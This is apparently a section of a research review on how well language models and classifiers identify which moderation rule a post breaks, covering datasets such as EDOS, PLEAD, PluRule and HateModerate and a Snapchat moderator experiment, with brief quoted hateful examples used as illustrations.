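| Type | Comments | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
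| Casual use of gendered slurs | 182 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Descriptive attacks | 205 | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Stereotypes and fixed differences | 119 | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| Threats of harm | 16 | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Backhanded compliments | 18 | 0% | 17% | 83% |

Across all eleven types, the three annotators agreed on about 18 percent of the comments and gave three different answers for about 35 percent. Some of the disagreement probably came from doubts about whether a comment was sexist at all, since an annotator who thought it harmless had no type to choose. The row for threats is odd, given how well the models recognised the wider category. Annotators may have split between "threat" and "incitement", which the four-way scheme combines.

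Stereotypes are the fourth most common type, so rarity can't explain why annotators gave three different answers more than half the time. An expert decided the final labels for those comments, so a model that disagrees with the expert may still agree with one of the three annotators. Kirk and colleagues reread 100 comments that all ten top systems had misclassified at the binary level. They judged that 24 of the official labels were wrong, and that nine of those 24 comments could take either label depending on context. These were the hardest comments, so the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is surely lower.

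Fine-grained labels don't always lead to this much disagreement. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied fans of otome games, a genre of romance games aimed mainly at women. Two annotators, both players for more than six years, marked 4,308 posts from Weibo and Reddit as toxic or not, and sorted the toxic ones by target into eight groups, such as players, developers and fictional characters. At the start of a pilot study, their agreement on the target (kappa) was 0.40. After they wrote a codebook together, it was 0.82 on the remaining posts, almost the same as the 0.84 for toxic or not.

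The models also did well. The best one for Weibo had a macro-F1 of 0.90 on toxicity and 0.80 on the eight targets, and the best one for Reddit had 0.89 and 0.79. Both drops are smaller than the one on EDOS, which has half as many categories. Whom a post attacks is probably easier to identify than what kind of prejudice it expresses, since the text often names the target. Two people who write a codebook together will also agree more than strangers would. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that eight categories are simply too many for people or models. It also matters what the categories distinguish and how clearly the codebook defines their boundaries.

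Better models have not yet solved the problem in tests on sexism. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) trained a small model on EDOS and passed its uncertain cases to larger models, which argued in the roles of a linguist, a psychologist and others before another model made the decision. This added 3.9 points on the binary task but only 1 point on the four categories. They also tried GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, on a different yes-or-no sexism test. Its F1 for sexist tweets was 0.70, against 0.82 for their own system. GPT-5.2 had only a simple prompt and no training on that dataset's definition of sexism, so it may have applied a different but reasonable one. For videos, *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) found that naming the kinds of sexism was much harder than detecting it, even for large models, and that objectification was the hardest kind.

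### PLEAD: breaking a rule into its elements

EDOS annotators had to match a whole comment to a whole definition. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) split this decision into smaller ones in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*. They argued that a model can't work out a policy from labelled examples alone. Suppose "Immigrants are parasites" is labelled abusive and "I love artists" is labelled acceptable. Those two labels aren't enough to determine whether "Artists are parasites" is allowed, because that depends on whether the policy protects professions.

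Their dataset, PLEAD, is built around a written hate-speech policy. The method has four steps:

1. Take one rule from the policy. For example, posts may not make dehumanising comparisons about people on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as religion, disability or immigration status.
2. List the elements that the rule requires, which here are a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison.
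3. Mark the words in the post that supply each element.
4. Check whether every element is present. If one is missing, the post doesn't break the rule.

| Element | "Immigrants are parasites" | "Artists are parasites" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Immigrants | Artists |
| Protected characteristic | Immigrants (immigration status) | None |
| Dehumanising comparison | are parasites | are parasites |
| Breaks this rule? | Yes | No |

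A further element covers people who quote hate speech to reject it. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" contains a target, a protected characteristic and a derogatory opinion, but the post is allowed because its author objects to that opinion.

PLEAD has 3,535 posts. Of these, 994 break the rule on derogation, 883 the rule on dehumanisation, 585 the rule on threats and 173 the rule against supporting hate crimes, while 900 break no rule. The posts came from an earlier project in which people wrote posts to fool a classifier, so they are harder to classify than ordinary posts. Many of the harmless ones lack just one of the elements needed to break a rule.

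Three crowdworkers marked up each post after passing a quiz on the relevant rule. Calabrese and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators by dividing the longest sequence of words they both marked by the length of the longer marking. If one person marks "are parasites" and another only "parasites", agreement is 50 percent. In hateful posts, average agreement was 76 to 82 percent for the protected characteristic, 51 percent for the dehumanising comparison and 46 percent for the derogatory opinion.

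The low agreement figures overstate how much the annotators disagreed. One post claimed that homosexuality would end the family and lead to legal paedophilia. Some annotators marked the claim about the family and others the claim about paedophilia, which counts as zero agreement even though both claims are derogatory. An expert checked half of the data and approved between 91 and 99 percent of the annotations in hateful posts, depending on the element.

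However, these figures don't show that people can agree on which rule a post breaks. Someone else had already labeled each post with a rule, and the crowdworkers only had to find the words that justified it. The expert's approval also concerned only this evidence, not the choice of rule.

Calabrese and colleagues then trained a model to do the marking. It predicts which elements a post contains, then fills in the words for each. A fixed formula, with no learning involved, turns the elements into a decision. This means the explanation can't contradict the decision, as it might if a second program wrote the explanation afterwards.

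The model's F1 was 75 (out of 100) for deciding whether a post was hateful, and 57 for naming the rule it broke or correctly saying that it broke none. RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier trained only on the binary labels, scored about 80 for detecting hate on the same data. On this evidence, producing a structured explanation lowers the detection score by about five points, and the rule is still often wrong. The model produced a perfect set of markings for only 14 percent of posts, although crowdworkers matched each other exactly on 22 percent of the harmless posts.

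Its mistakes were at least easy to diagnose. In posts about several groups, it tended to attach the hateful phrase to the wrong one. It sometimes invented elements, replacing "couples" with "women" in a post about sexual behaviour. A moderator could notice such an error by comparing the marked words with the post. *Explainability and Hate Speech* later reused PLEAD to test this kind of explanation on moderators.

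A binary score can hide errors of this sort. Calabrese and colleagues trained RoBERTa five times, changing only the random starting point, and all five versions had an F1 between 79 and 81 on the main test. But on neutral sentences that mention groups such as women or gay people, one version was right 61 percent of the time and another only 21 percent. These two versions had learned quite different criteria for what makes a post hateful.

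### When one label is too few

OLID, EDOS and PLEAD each allow only one offence-type label per post. This restriction may cause some of the disagreement over EDOS labels. If a comment contains both a slur and a stereotype, two annotators can understand it the same way and still choose different types.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, examined what single labels leave out. Their three datasets focus on conversations with language models. Q-A-MLL and H-X-MLL contain prompts, the requests that users type, and R-A-MLL contains models' responses. H-X-MLL draws on HateXplain, an older collection of social media posts, but Kou and colleagues treat its texts as prompts. The 15 categories, one of them for harmless text, include illegal activity, fraud, physical harm and privacy violations.

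Labelling every category for every item is expensive, so Kou and colleagues did it only for the validation and test data. There, ten people marked all the categories that applied, and a category counted if most of them chose it. Each of the 88,762 training items has just one label, for the most obvious category. The paper reports 24,034 labels on 15,063 fully labelled items, about 1.6 each, but its data table adds up to only 10,000 such items.

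Giving a prompt only one label when it fits two categories causes errors in both training and testing. One prompt asks how to exploit minors for illegal financial schemes. If its only label is "illegal activity", a model trained on it learns that "child exploitation" is wrong. In a test, a model that correctly names both categories loses marks for the second. Single-label scores can therefore be too high for a model that has learned only the obvious category and too low for one that has learned both.

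Kou and colleagues guessed the missing labels in the training data from similar prompts and from how often categories occur together. They graded models by mean average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks all the items in each category above all the items outside it. Their model reached 0.50 on Q-A-MLL, 0.31 on R-A-MLL and 0.21 on H-X-MLL. On Q-A-MLL, the best earlier method they tested got 0.45, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 0.30 without any training on the task. The comparison with GPT-4o is a bit unfair, because they converted its answers to yes or no, which can't rank one item above another. They also offer a proof that guessed labels beat single ones, but it assumes that the guesses are at least as reliable as treating every unmarked category as absent.

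How often an item needs several labels depends heavily on the list of categories. A category such as "illegal activity" overlaps almost by definition with fraud, child exploitation and malware. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found fewer than five otome posts that attacked more than one group, and Calabrese and colleagues found more than one hateful opinion in only about 3 percent of the hateful posts they checked.

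In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) also let annotators give a conversation with a language model several labels, and added a "needs caution" category for ambiguous cases so that annotators didn't have to choose between "safe" and a named kind of harm. Annotators used it 3,461 times, more often than any category of harm. Agreement among the twelve annotators was about 74 percent, a raw percentage that isn't comparable with the kappas above.

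### Researchers' categories and a platform's rules

The labels in these datasets record what annotators thought, not which rule a platform enforced. EDOS annotators followed guidelines written by Kirk and colleagues, and they saw each comment without its thread or its author. PLEAD starts from a policy, but the policy is a codebook from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. Calabrese and colleagues consider the codebook very similar to what platforms give their moderators. Kou and colleagues adapted their categories from OpenAI's 2023 usage policy, but their annotators, rather than OpenAI, decided what fell under each.

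A model's score on such categories can be a poor guide to how well it would identify which of a platform's rules a comment breaks. If a site has one rule against all sexism, a model that confuses descriptive attacks with stereotypes would still cite the right rule, so its low score on the eleven types would greatly understate its performance. On a site that forbids attacks on women but tolerates stereotypes, the same confusion would lead to removing allowed comments or keeping forbidden ones. HateModerate comes closer to the moderator's task because it starts from a platform's published rules.

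The mix of posts is also artificial. In EDOS, 24 percent of the comments are sexist, whereas Kirk and colleagues mention estimates that as little as 0.1 or 1 percent of content on real platforms is abusive. If a detector caught 85 percent of sexist comments and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, 84 percent of its flags would be correct on data like EDOS, but only 15 percent would be correct if 1 percent of comments were sexist. In that second case, most of the flagged comments passed to a model that sorts them into kinds of sexism would have no correct category. The tests on the finer levels leave such comments out.

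## Tests on written rules: can models say which rule was broken?

A model that can detect every toxicity category still can't cite rule 6 of the gardening forum, because it was never given the forum's rules. Researchers increasingly give language models the rules along with the post. The models can then name a rule, but in tests that check their answers, they are much better at detecting a violation than at naming the rule a moderator or annotator recorded.

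### Putting the rules in the prompt

The forum could prompt a model with its six rules and the rose post, and ask which rule the post breaks, if any. If the forum later added a rule against recommending banned pesticides, it would only have to add a line to the prompt. The developers of a model trained on fixed categories would have to collect and label posts about pesticides and train the model again, because its list of possible answers is final once training ends.

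A large platform's rules fill many pages. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's.

A prompt can list the rules without requiring the model to say which one was broken. *Decoding the Rule Book* gave ChatGPT a prompt with all the rules of a subreddit, one of Reddit's self-governing communities, and instructed it to answer "unsafe" if a text was prohibited and "safe" if it wasn't. In the notation introduced earlier, the model receives all m rules but has to return only v.

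### From kinds of rule to single rules, 2021 to 2024

Before prompts became the usual method, researchers trained models on past removals. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) introduced NormVio, a dataset built from 51,000 Reddit conversations. About 20,000 of these ended in a comment that a moderator had removed while publicly citing a rule. Because subreddits have thousands of different rules, Park and colleagues grouped them into nine categories, such as incivility and spam. Their best model also used the community and the earlier conversation as input, and did nearly 50 percent better than models without that context. It could identify that a comment broke some rule about spam, but not which one.

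Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, showed how many removals a toxicity classifier would miss. Over three weeks they collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits, along with each subreddit's rules, and noted which comments the moderators removed. They then scored the removed comments with three classifiers trained to find hateful or offensive tweets. For 82 percent of the removed comments, the three scores averaged 0.5 or lower. One comment, probably self-promotion, told a Minecraft player to contact someone on Instagram and scored 0.01. When Ye and colleagues read about 800 removed comments, they judged 72 percent inoffensive. Their own models predicted only whether a comment would be removed, and they listed predicting the broken rule as a problem for future research.

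Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, put the rules of 95 subreddits into prompts for GPT-3.5 in 2023. For each subreddit, they used 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that moderators had kept. In the median subreddit, the model's answers matched the moderators' decisions on 64 percent of comments, with a precision of 83 percent and a recall of 40 percent. Accuracy was 82 percent on r/movies but only 38 percent on r/askscience, where users expect expert answers. With the same prompts and comments, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a median recall of 63 percent, and the June version had 40 percent.

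Kumar and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 to list the rules each comment broke, and it cited 467 of the 562 rules at least once. But they compared only its decisions to remove or keep comments with the moderators' decisions, so how often it cited the right rule is unknown.

Kolla, Salunkhe and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *LLM-Mod*, looked more closely at GPT-3.5's reasoning. They gave it 600 posts that followed their subreddit's rules and 144 that broke one. It passed 92.3 percent of the acceptable posts but flagged only 43.1 percent of the violating posts. It did well when a keyword revealed the violation, such as "what if" on a history forum that bans hypothetical questions, but badly when it had to work out the poster's position. For example, r/changemyview requires people to post an opinion they hold themselves. GPT-3.5 found no violation in a post that declared running the best exercise,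 but attributed this view to a friend and said that weight-lifting had worked better for the poster. The sample is small, and because removed posts are hard to obtain, Kolla and colleagues wrote many of the violating posts themselves or had ChatGPT draft them.

### PluRule: choosing from a community's own rules

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models can identify which rule a comment broke. It has 13,371 rule-breaking comments from 1,989 subreddits, which have 2,885 different rules between them. It pairs each one with a comment from the same discussion that drew no reply from a moderator, which it treats as compliant. The model receives a comment and the subreddit's rules, then picks one rule or "No rules broken".

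The correct answers come from moderators' public replies, such as "Rule 3 – No personal attacks". Kachwala and colleagues used software to compare the wording of about 9 million of these replies with their subreddits' current rules. They kept a reply if it closely resembled exactly one rule. A language model then checked that the moderator was enforcing the rule and not just discussing it. The researchers also read 100 of the replies and decided for themselves which rule each one cited, and the automatic labels matched their judgment for 96.

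Half the comments in the test are compliant, so a program that always answers "No rules broken" gets 50 percent. The best result came from GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting on high:

| Model | All answers correct | Right rule named for violating comments | Compliant comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 52.4% | 32.4% | 72.4% |
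| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 49.4% | 41.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 57.7% | 43.3% | 72.1% |

GPT-5.2 is better at naming broken rules than its score in the first column suggests. Kachwala and colleagues conclude from that score that it barely beats a trivial baseline, but the baseline always answers "No rules broken" and so never names a rule. A random guess would name the right rule about 12 percent of the time, since a subreddit has seven or eight rules on average. The ranking also changes in the second column, which Mazzoni and Failla call violating-rule recall. The Thinking version of Qwen, an openly available model, scores below 50 percent overall yet names almost as many rules correctly as GPT-5.2.

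GPT-5.2's false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using it. It cited a rule for 28 percent of the compliant comments. On a forum where 2 percent of comments break a rule, close to the removal rate Ye and colleagues found in English subreddits, those error rates would produce about 270 false accusations and about nine correct citations per 1,000 comments. Ordinary comments may be easier to judge, because Kachwala and colleagues chose compliant comments from the same discussions as the rule-breaking ones and preferred those with few votes. Some of these compliant comments may also have broken a rule without any moderator noticing.

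More context helped a little. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 percent with only the rules and the comment, and 57.7 percent when it was also given the earlier discussion, the original post and information about who wrote what. Adding images did not improve results.

The type of rule made a much larger difference. Mazzoni and Failla list GPT-5.2's accuracy for each type, again counting both the violating comments and their compliant partners:

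| Type of rule | Pairs of comments | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% |
| Spoilers | 105 | 56% |
| Hate speech | 72 | 53% |
| Evidence required | 46 | 47% |
| Reposts | 83 | 44% |
| Low effort | 21 | 43% |
| Location | 25 | 30% |

The lowest figures come from very few comments. The result for low effort is based on 21 pairs, so it could easily be off by 15 points in either direction. Still, the order is plausible, since a rude comment is rude on most sites, but a model can't spot a repost without access to earlier posts. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do best on rules that many communities share. The results for civility and self-promotion fit this explanation, but across all types of rule, there was only a weak link between how common a rule is and how well the models handle it.

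### "You must work for Dell"

A mistake that GPT-5.2 made on r/santamonica, a subreddit about a Californian city, is hard to score. In December 2020, users were arguing about a lawsuit over redeveloping the Fairmont Miramar hotel. One said hotels bring customers and tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", accused Dell, apparently the hotel's owner, of avoiding taxes, and called him "a right wing a-hole".

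Two of the subreddit's seven rules are relevant. Rule 2 requires people to respect other users of the subreddit and to disagree without personal attacks. Rule 6 forbids calling people paid shills just because they disagree. The recorded answer is rule 6. GPT-5.2 chose rule 2 because it took "right wing a-hole" as a personal attack.

That reason is weak, because Rule 2 protects the subreddit's users and nothing suggests that Dell was one. But the comment accused a user of working for Dell, and a moderator could fairly call that a personal attack. If so, the comment broke both rules, and GPT-5.2's answer was defensible even though its reason was wrong.

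Rule 6 is still the better rule to cite because it describes exactly what the commenter did. Someone told only to respect others might delete the insult to Dell and keep accusing people of being paid. PluRule gives no credit for citing rule 2, whereas a test that only checked whether a model detected a violation would have given full credit.

### Facebook's 41 policies

The gap between detecting a violation and identifying the broken rule is wider when there are more rules to choose from. In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla reported results on HateModerate, a dataset of sentences sorted by the 41 provisions of Facebook's hate-speech policy. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read rules and posts as ordinary text and return a choice from a list, with probabilities. Of the 3,302 test sentences, 59 percent broke a provision.

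They ran each model with only the policies and then with precedents added, which are earlier moderation decisions shown to the model as examples. They also tried precedents without any policy text, replacing each policy's name with a meaningless code. The F1 column below is for violation detection, and the last column is calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Model and information | F1 | Violating sentences flagged | Right policy named | Harmless sentences flagged |
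|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, policies only | 74.4 | 100% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Laya, policies and precedents | 74.5 | 99.7% | 25.4% | 99% |
| Jev, policies only | 80.2 | 98.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Jev, policies and precedents | 83.0 | 96.5% | 54.3% | 52% |
| Jev, precedents with coded names | 86.8 | 92.6% | 40.7% | 30% |

Laya flagged every sentence in the test, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it can detect violations. Any program that flagged everything would get the same F1 of 74.4. Jev detected violations better, but when given only the policies, it named the right one for little more than a quarter of the violating sentences. If Facebook had sent a notice for each of Jev's flags, about 19 percent of the notices would have cited the right policy, or 41 percent if Jev had also been given precedents.

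A model can score well on detection while naming the wrong rule, because it needs only a rough match to flag a sentence. A sentence that compares immigrants to vermin resembles several provisions on hate speech, and the flag counts as correct whichever one the model picks. Adding precedents to the policies raised Jev's F1 by less than three points but nearly doubled the share of policies it named correctly. The configuration with the best F1 is the wrong choice for writing notices, because it names fewer policies correctly than the one with both policies and precedents.

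### How precedents help

To find precedents, Mazzoni and Failla turned every sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. For each new sentence, the software picked the five closest from a separate set of 3,309 labelled sentences and added them to the model's input, along with the decision on each. On the gardening forum, the model might see the rose post alongside an earlier one, "Only a fool waters at noon", which a moderator had removed under rule 2.

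Precedents can show how people apply a rule whose wording leaves room for interpretation, but the test with coded names suggests that much of their benefit comes from copying the decision in a similar case. In that test, Jev had no policy text and still named 40.7 percent of the policies correctly, compared with 27.6 percent when it had all the text but no cases. The comparison slightly favours the precedents, because with them Jev only had to choose among the policies attached to the five cases, or no policy at all.

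On PluRule's test set, precedents from the same subreddit raised Jev's violating-rule recall from 35.3 to 43.9 percent, about the same as GPT-5.2's. In the six subreddits with the most data, recall rose from 37.1 to 62.3 percent. Without precedents, Jev flagged 60.4 percent of the violating comments in those six subreddits, but in more than a third of these correct flags it cited a different rule from the moderator, as GPT-5.2 did with the Dell comment. With precedents, it did so in about a sixth of its correct flags.

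Small communities benefit less from precedents because they have few past decisions. In the PluRule test set, the retrieved cases included the right rule for 52 percent of civility violations but only 8 percent of location-rule violations. These gaps matter most when the model is given only precedents and can't choose a rule outside them. In that set-up, Jev got 58.3 percent of all answers right, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 57.7 percent, but named the right rule for only 26.5 percent of the violating comments. Its total was higher because it answered "No rules broken" much more often. Mazzoni and Failla also warn that precedents may pass on the inconsistencies and biases of earlier moderators.

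Jev gives a confidence score with each choice, which could help a site decide which cases to send to a person. On the PluRule test set, with rules and precedents, 41 percent of its decisions had a score of at least 0.8. Of these, 67.6 percent were correct, compared with 53.6 percent of all its decisions. A site that acted automatically on these high-scoring decisions would still get about one in three wrong.

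### ModQ: smaller models trained to pick a rule

Small models can use a list of rules. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, together called ModQ, to treat moderation as a reading-comprehension task. ModQ-Extract receives a comment and the community's full list of rules, and marks the part of the list that contains the broken rule. ModQ-Select scores the comment against each rule separately and picks the rule with the highest score.

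Both models learn from past moderation decisions, but they take the rules as input, so a community can change its rules without retraining the model. Samory and colleagues shuffled and renumbered the rules during training, and sometimes left one out, to stop ModQ-Extract from memorising, for example, that rule 3 is always about spam.

They used NormVio's Reddit data and a new dataset of 40,534 comments from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, including the reasons that moderators gave, and Samory and colleagues could recover the rules as they stood on the day of each removal. In October 2025 they reported these results for ModQ-Select:

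| Kind of rule | Macro-F1 on Reddit | Macro-F1 on Lemmy |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Incivility | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Spam | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Format | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Off-topic | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Publishing private details | 0.76 | 0.97 |

These scores are much higher than GPT-5.2's, but they measure an easier task. ModQ picks a single rule, which Samory and colleagues then converted to its category to compare ModQ with older systems. If a community has separate rules against personal attacks and name-calling, confusing them doesn't lower the score as long as both count as incivility. Each score is also the average of two F1 scores, one for comments in the category and one for all the others, so a model that never predicts a rare category still scores close to 0.5. Samory and colleagues don't report how often ModQ picks the exact rule.

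A very simple baseline, trained separately for each community and weighing only the words in a comment, also did well on Lemmy. It scored between 0.68 and 0.93 there, depending on the kind of rule, but no higher than 0.49 on Reddit. The Reddit data have only about 22 comments per community, compared with about 98 on Lemmy, so the baseline probably had too little training data. ModQ's advantage is clearest where each community has little data, which is where volunteer moderators most need a ready-made tool.

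Samory and colleagues also tested ModQ on 20 communities and 20 rules left out of the training data. Its scores fell but mostly stayed above those of the older systems. Its most common mistake was labeling a violating comment safe. When it did flag a comment, it sometimes confused content rules with format rules. The two overlap in practice, since one community may file "mark spoilers" under content while another may treat tagging as format.

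### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-5.2 may well name rules better. Majumdar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 in September 2026, using 4,000 Bluesky posts and the platform's written policy, but their main scores measure whether the models can tell safe posts from unsafe ones. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, GPT-5.6 had 0.41, and Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change these scores.

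The test does show that a more detailed policy helps. The models flagged far too many posts when they had only a short description of each label, such as "rude" or "threat". Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the written policy with examples of past decisions. Gemini 3.5 did about as well, at 0.59, but cost 2.7 times as much to run, and GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much. These results are compatible with the gains that Mazzoni and Failla found, because they added precedents to the rules and measured whether the model named the right rule.

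Majumdar and colleagues compared the labels that two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, chose for 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Both models had an F1 of 0.92 at separating safe posts from unsafe ones, and they usually chose the same label. When they differed, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. For a post that insulted Christ in crude sexual terms, Gemma 4 chose "intolerance" because of the attack on Christians, while Qwen 3.5 chose "rude" because of the language. Two of the researchers judged which model had chosen better in each disagreement. On this post, one accepted both labels and the other preferred "intolerance". Across all the disagreements, the two researchers agreed little (kappa 0.27), so there was often no clear right answer.

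### What the moderators' records leave out

Most of these tests assume that each violating post has one correct rule. Kachwala and colleagues discarded 174,412 moderator replies, about one for every four they matched to a single rule, because each resembled several rules. Some of those subreddits may have had two similar rules, but other comments probably broke more than one rule. For the remaining comments, the recorded rule is only the one the moderator chose to mention. A fairer test would have several moderators mark every rule a comment breaks. It would accept any of those rules as correct and record which fits best.

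The rules may also have changed since the moderators made their decisions. PluRule's decisions date from 2005 to early 2023, but Reddit provides only current rules, so Kachwala and colleagues matched the decisions to the rules of November 2025. A moderator in 2015 may have enforced a rule with the same title but a different meaning. ModQ's Lemmy data avoid this problem, but Samory and colleagues extracted the rules from each community's description with a language model, which was correct about 87 percent of the time.

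Many moderators give no reason for their decisions. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, ending in November 2022. Of 3.7 million comments that moderators or their software had removed or approved, only 594,000, or 16 percent, came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. Kachwala and colleagues note that moderators often remove serious offences silently, so PluRule probably contains too few of them. Deleted discussions reduced the sample further. Kachwala and colleagues matched 672,493 moderator replies to a rule but could build only 16,289 pairs of comments, mostly because users or moderators had deleted part of the discussion. Threats, which are among the most important violations to identify correctly, may be especially likely to disappear this way.

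A stated reason can also be wrong. Alipour and colleagues found a comment that said some people were "too entrenched in education". Reddit's automatic moderation tool removed it under a ban on transgender topics because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". Kachwala and colleagues excluded accounts whose names suggested they were bots, which should keep most errors of this kind out of PluRule.

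Human moderators disagree too. In the logs, about one moderation action in seven was part of a case where at least two moderators, human or automatic, made opposite decisions. The logs came mostly from political or controversial subreddits, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models the rules of each subreddit and asked whether to remove or approve a comment. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on comments that human moderators handled without dispute, and 0.51, about what guessing would achieve, on comments they disagreed about. Moderators who disagree about whether to remove a comment are also unlikely to agree on which rule it broke.

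Nobody has measured how well people do on PluRule itself. When Kachwala and colleagues checked their labels, all three annotators chose the same rule in 85 of 100 cases, but they were reading the moderator's explanation, which often quoted the rule. GPT-5.2 had to identify the rule from the comment. Until experienced moderators do the same task, it will be hard to say how much of the gap between 43 percent and 100 percent is due to the model.

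## Experiments and surveys with moderators: does naming the rule help?

Naming the right rule is of little use to moderators unless it helps them decide faster or more accurately. PluRule and the other tests on written rules measured models working alone, so they can't show whether it does. Studies of people working with rules or explanations are rarer, and most use crowdworkers. In an experiment at Snapchat with professionals, showing them the rule made no difference to their speed.

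### The Snapchat experiment

*Explainability and Hate Speech* is the work of researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Snap, Snapchat's parent company. They asked 25 of the platform's moderators, none of them new hires, to judge 2,400 posts each from PLEAD, the dataset of marked-up hate speech. Each moderator judged 800 posts in each of three views:

- The post alone.
- The post with the text of the rule it allegedly broke. The researchers call this a generic explanation, because every post that breaks the rule gets the same text.
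- The post with the relevant words marked, which is a structured explanation.

A generic explanation for "immigrants are parasites" is a paragraph about dehumanising speech that targets protected characteristics, including comparisons to insects. The structured explanation marks "immigrants" and "are parasites" and labels each with the part of the rule it matches. In all three views, the moderators judged whether the post violated the platform's policy.

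The explanations came from PLEAD's human annotators because the best model for producing them had an F1 of only about 53, and the researchers wanted to know how useful a correct explanation is. They added some errors to imitate a good but imperfect model. In each view, 80 percent of the posts broke a rule and had a correct explanation, 10 percent broke a rule but had a wrong explanation, and 10 percent broke no rule but had an explanation claiming they did. In one altered example, the poster wanted to travel the world with "my trans boyfriend" but avoid Muslim countries, calling them full of terrorists. The false explanation marked the boyfriend as the target.

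Without any explanation, the fastest moderator took 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03, so the analysis allowed for each person's usual speed as well as the length of the post. The table compares the two kinds of explanation with the post alone:

| | Text of the rule | Marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Statistically significant | No | Yes |
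| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| No clear change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who used it consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Used it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored it | 3 | 2 |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, and marking the words saved 7.4 percent of that time. For someone who judges 1,000 posts, that is about 22 minutes out of five hours. Asked which view they preferred, 84 percent of the moderators chose the marked words and 8 percent chose the rule text.

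The estimate for the rule text has a standard error of 0.32 seconds, so the true saving is unlikely to exceed about 0.6 seconds, or 3 percent.

The benefit of the marked words depended partly on when a moderator saw them. All three moderators who became slower with the marked words had seen them first. Of the nine who saw them first, two became faster, compared with seven of the other 16. Almost half of the moderators found that the posts differed from their usual work in slang or topic, so they may have needed time to adjust at the beginning. The researchers varied the order of the three views to spread this adjustment across them. The marked words came first slightly more often than the other views, so the order doesn't explain why the marked words saved time.

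Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. When moderators saw only the post, their individual accuracy ranged from 73 to 92 percent. These figures may understate their skill, because the researchers graded them against crowdworkers' labels, and a professional who disagrees with a crowdworker may well be right.

### Why the rule text saved no time

A classifier with categories and a lookup table can offer a moderator little more than the text of the rule. In this experiment, that text was probably a better guide than a real classifier would have provided, and it still saved no time. This is evidence against the simple claim that a category label speeds up review.

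*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of how language models can support moderation, similarly argues that models that highlight relevant policy clauses reduce the mental effort of matching content to complex rules. In support, it cites LLM-Mod, the study that tested how well GPT-3.5 spots violations. The Snapchat moderators had the relevant clause on their screens, but most looked at it only when they were unsure.

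Experienced moderators know the policy by heart, so the paragraph probably told them little. A moderator would also have seen much the same paragraph more than 200 times in 800 posts, because about 28 percent of PLEAD's posts break the rule on derogation. The marked words were different for every post and pointed to the evidence, but moderators said they sometimes had to read the whole post to understand them.

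The moderators in the experiment only had to say whether a post violated the policy, not which rule it broke, so the result doesn't show that rule names are useless. On the gardening forum, a moderator with the same task could stop reading the rose post at "idiot" and press "violation" without noticing the advertisement. If the moderator also had to choose rule 2 or rule 6 from a menu, pick a penalty and write a notice, a suggested rule might save time on those steps.

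The posts were also all in English and about hate speech, so the rule text only distinguished between a few similar rules. Rule text might be more useful in a queue that mixes threats, scams and spoilers, especially if different staff handle each type. New moderators might also benefit more. The researchers expected explanations to help recently trained crowdworkers more than people who already knew the policy.

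### Highlighted words without a rule

The marked view drew attention to certain words and labelled the part each one played in the violation. The Snapchat experiment can't show which of these saved the time. The difference matters because standard methods can highlight the words that most influenced a binary classifier's answer without labelling the part they played in the violation.

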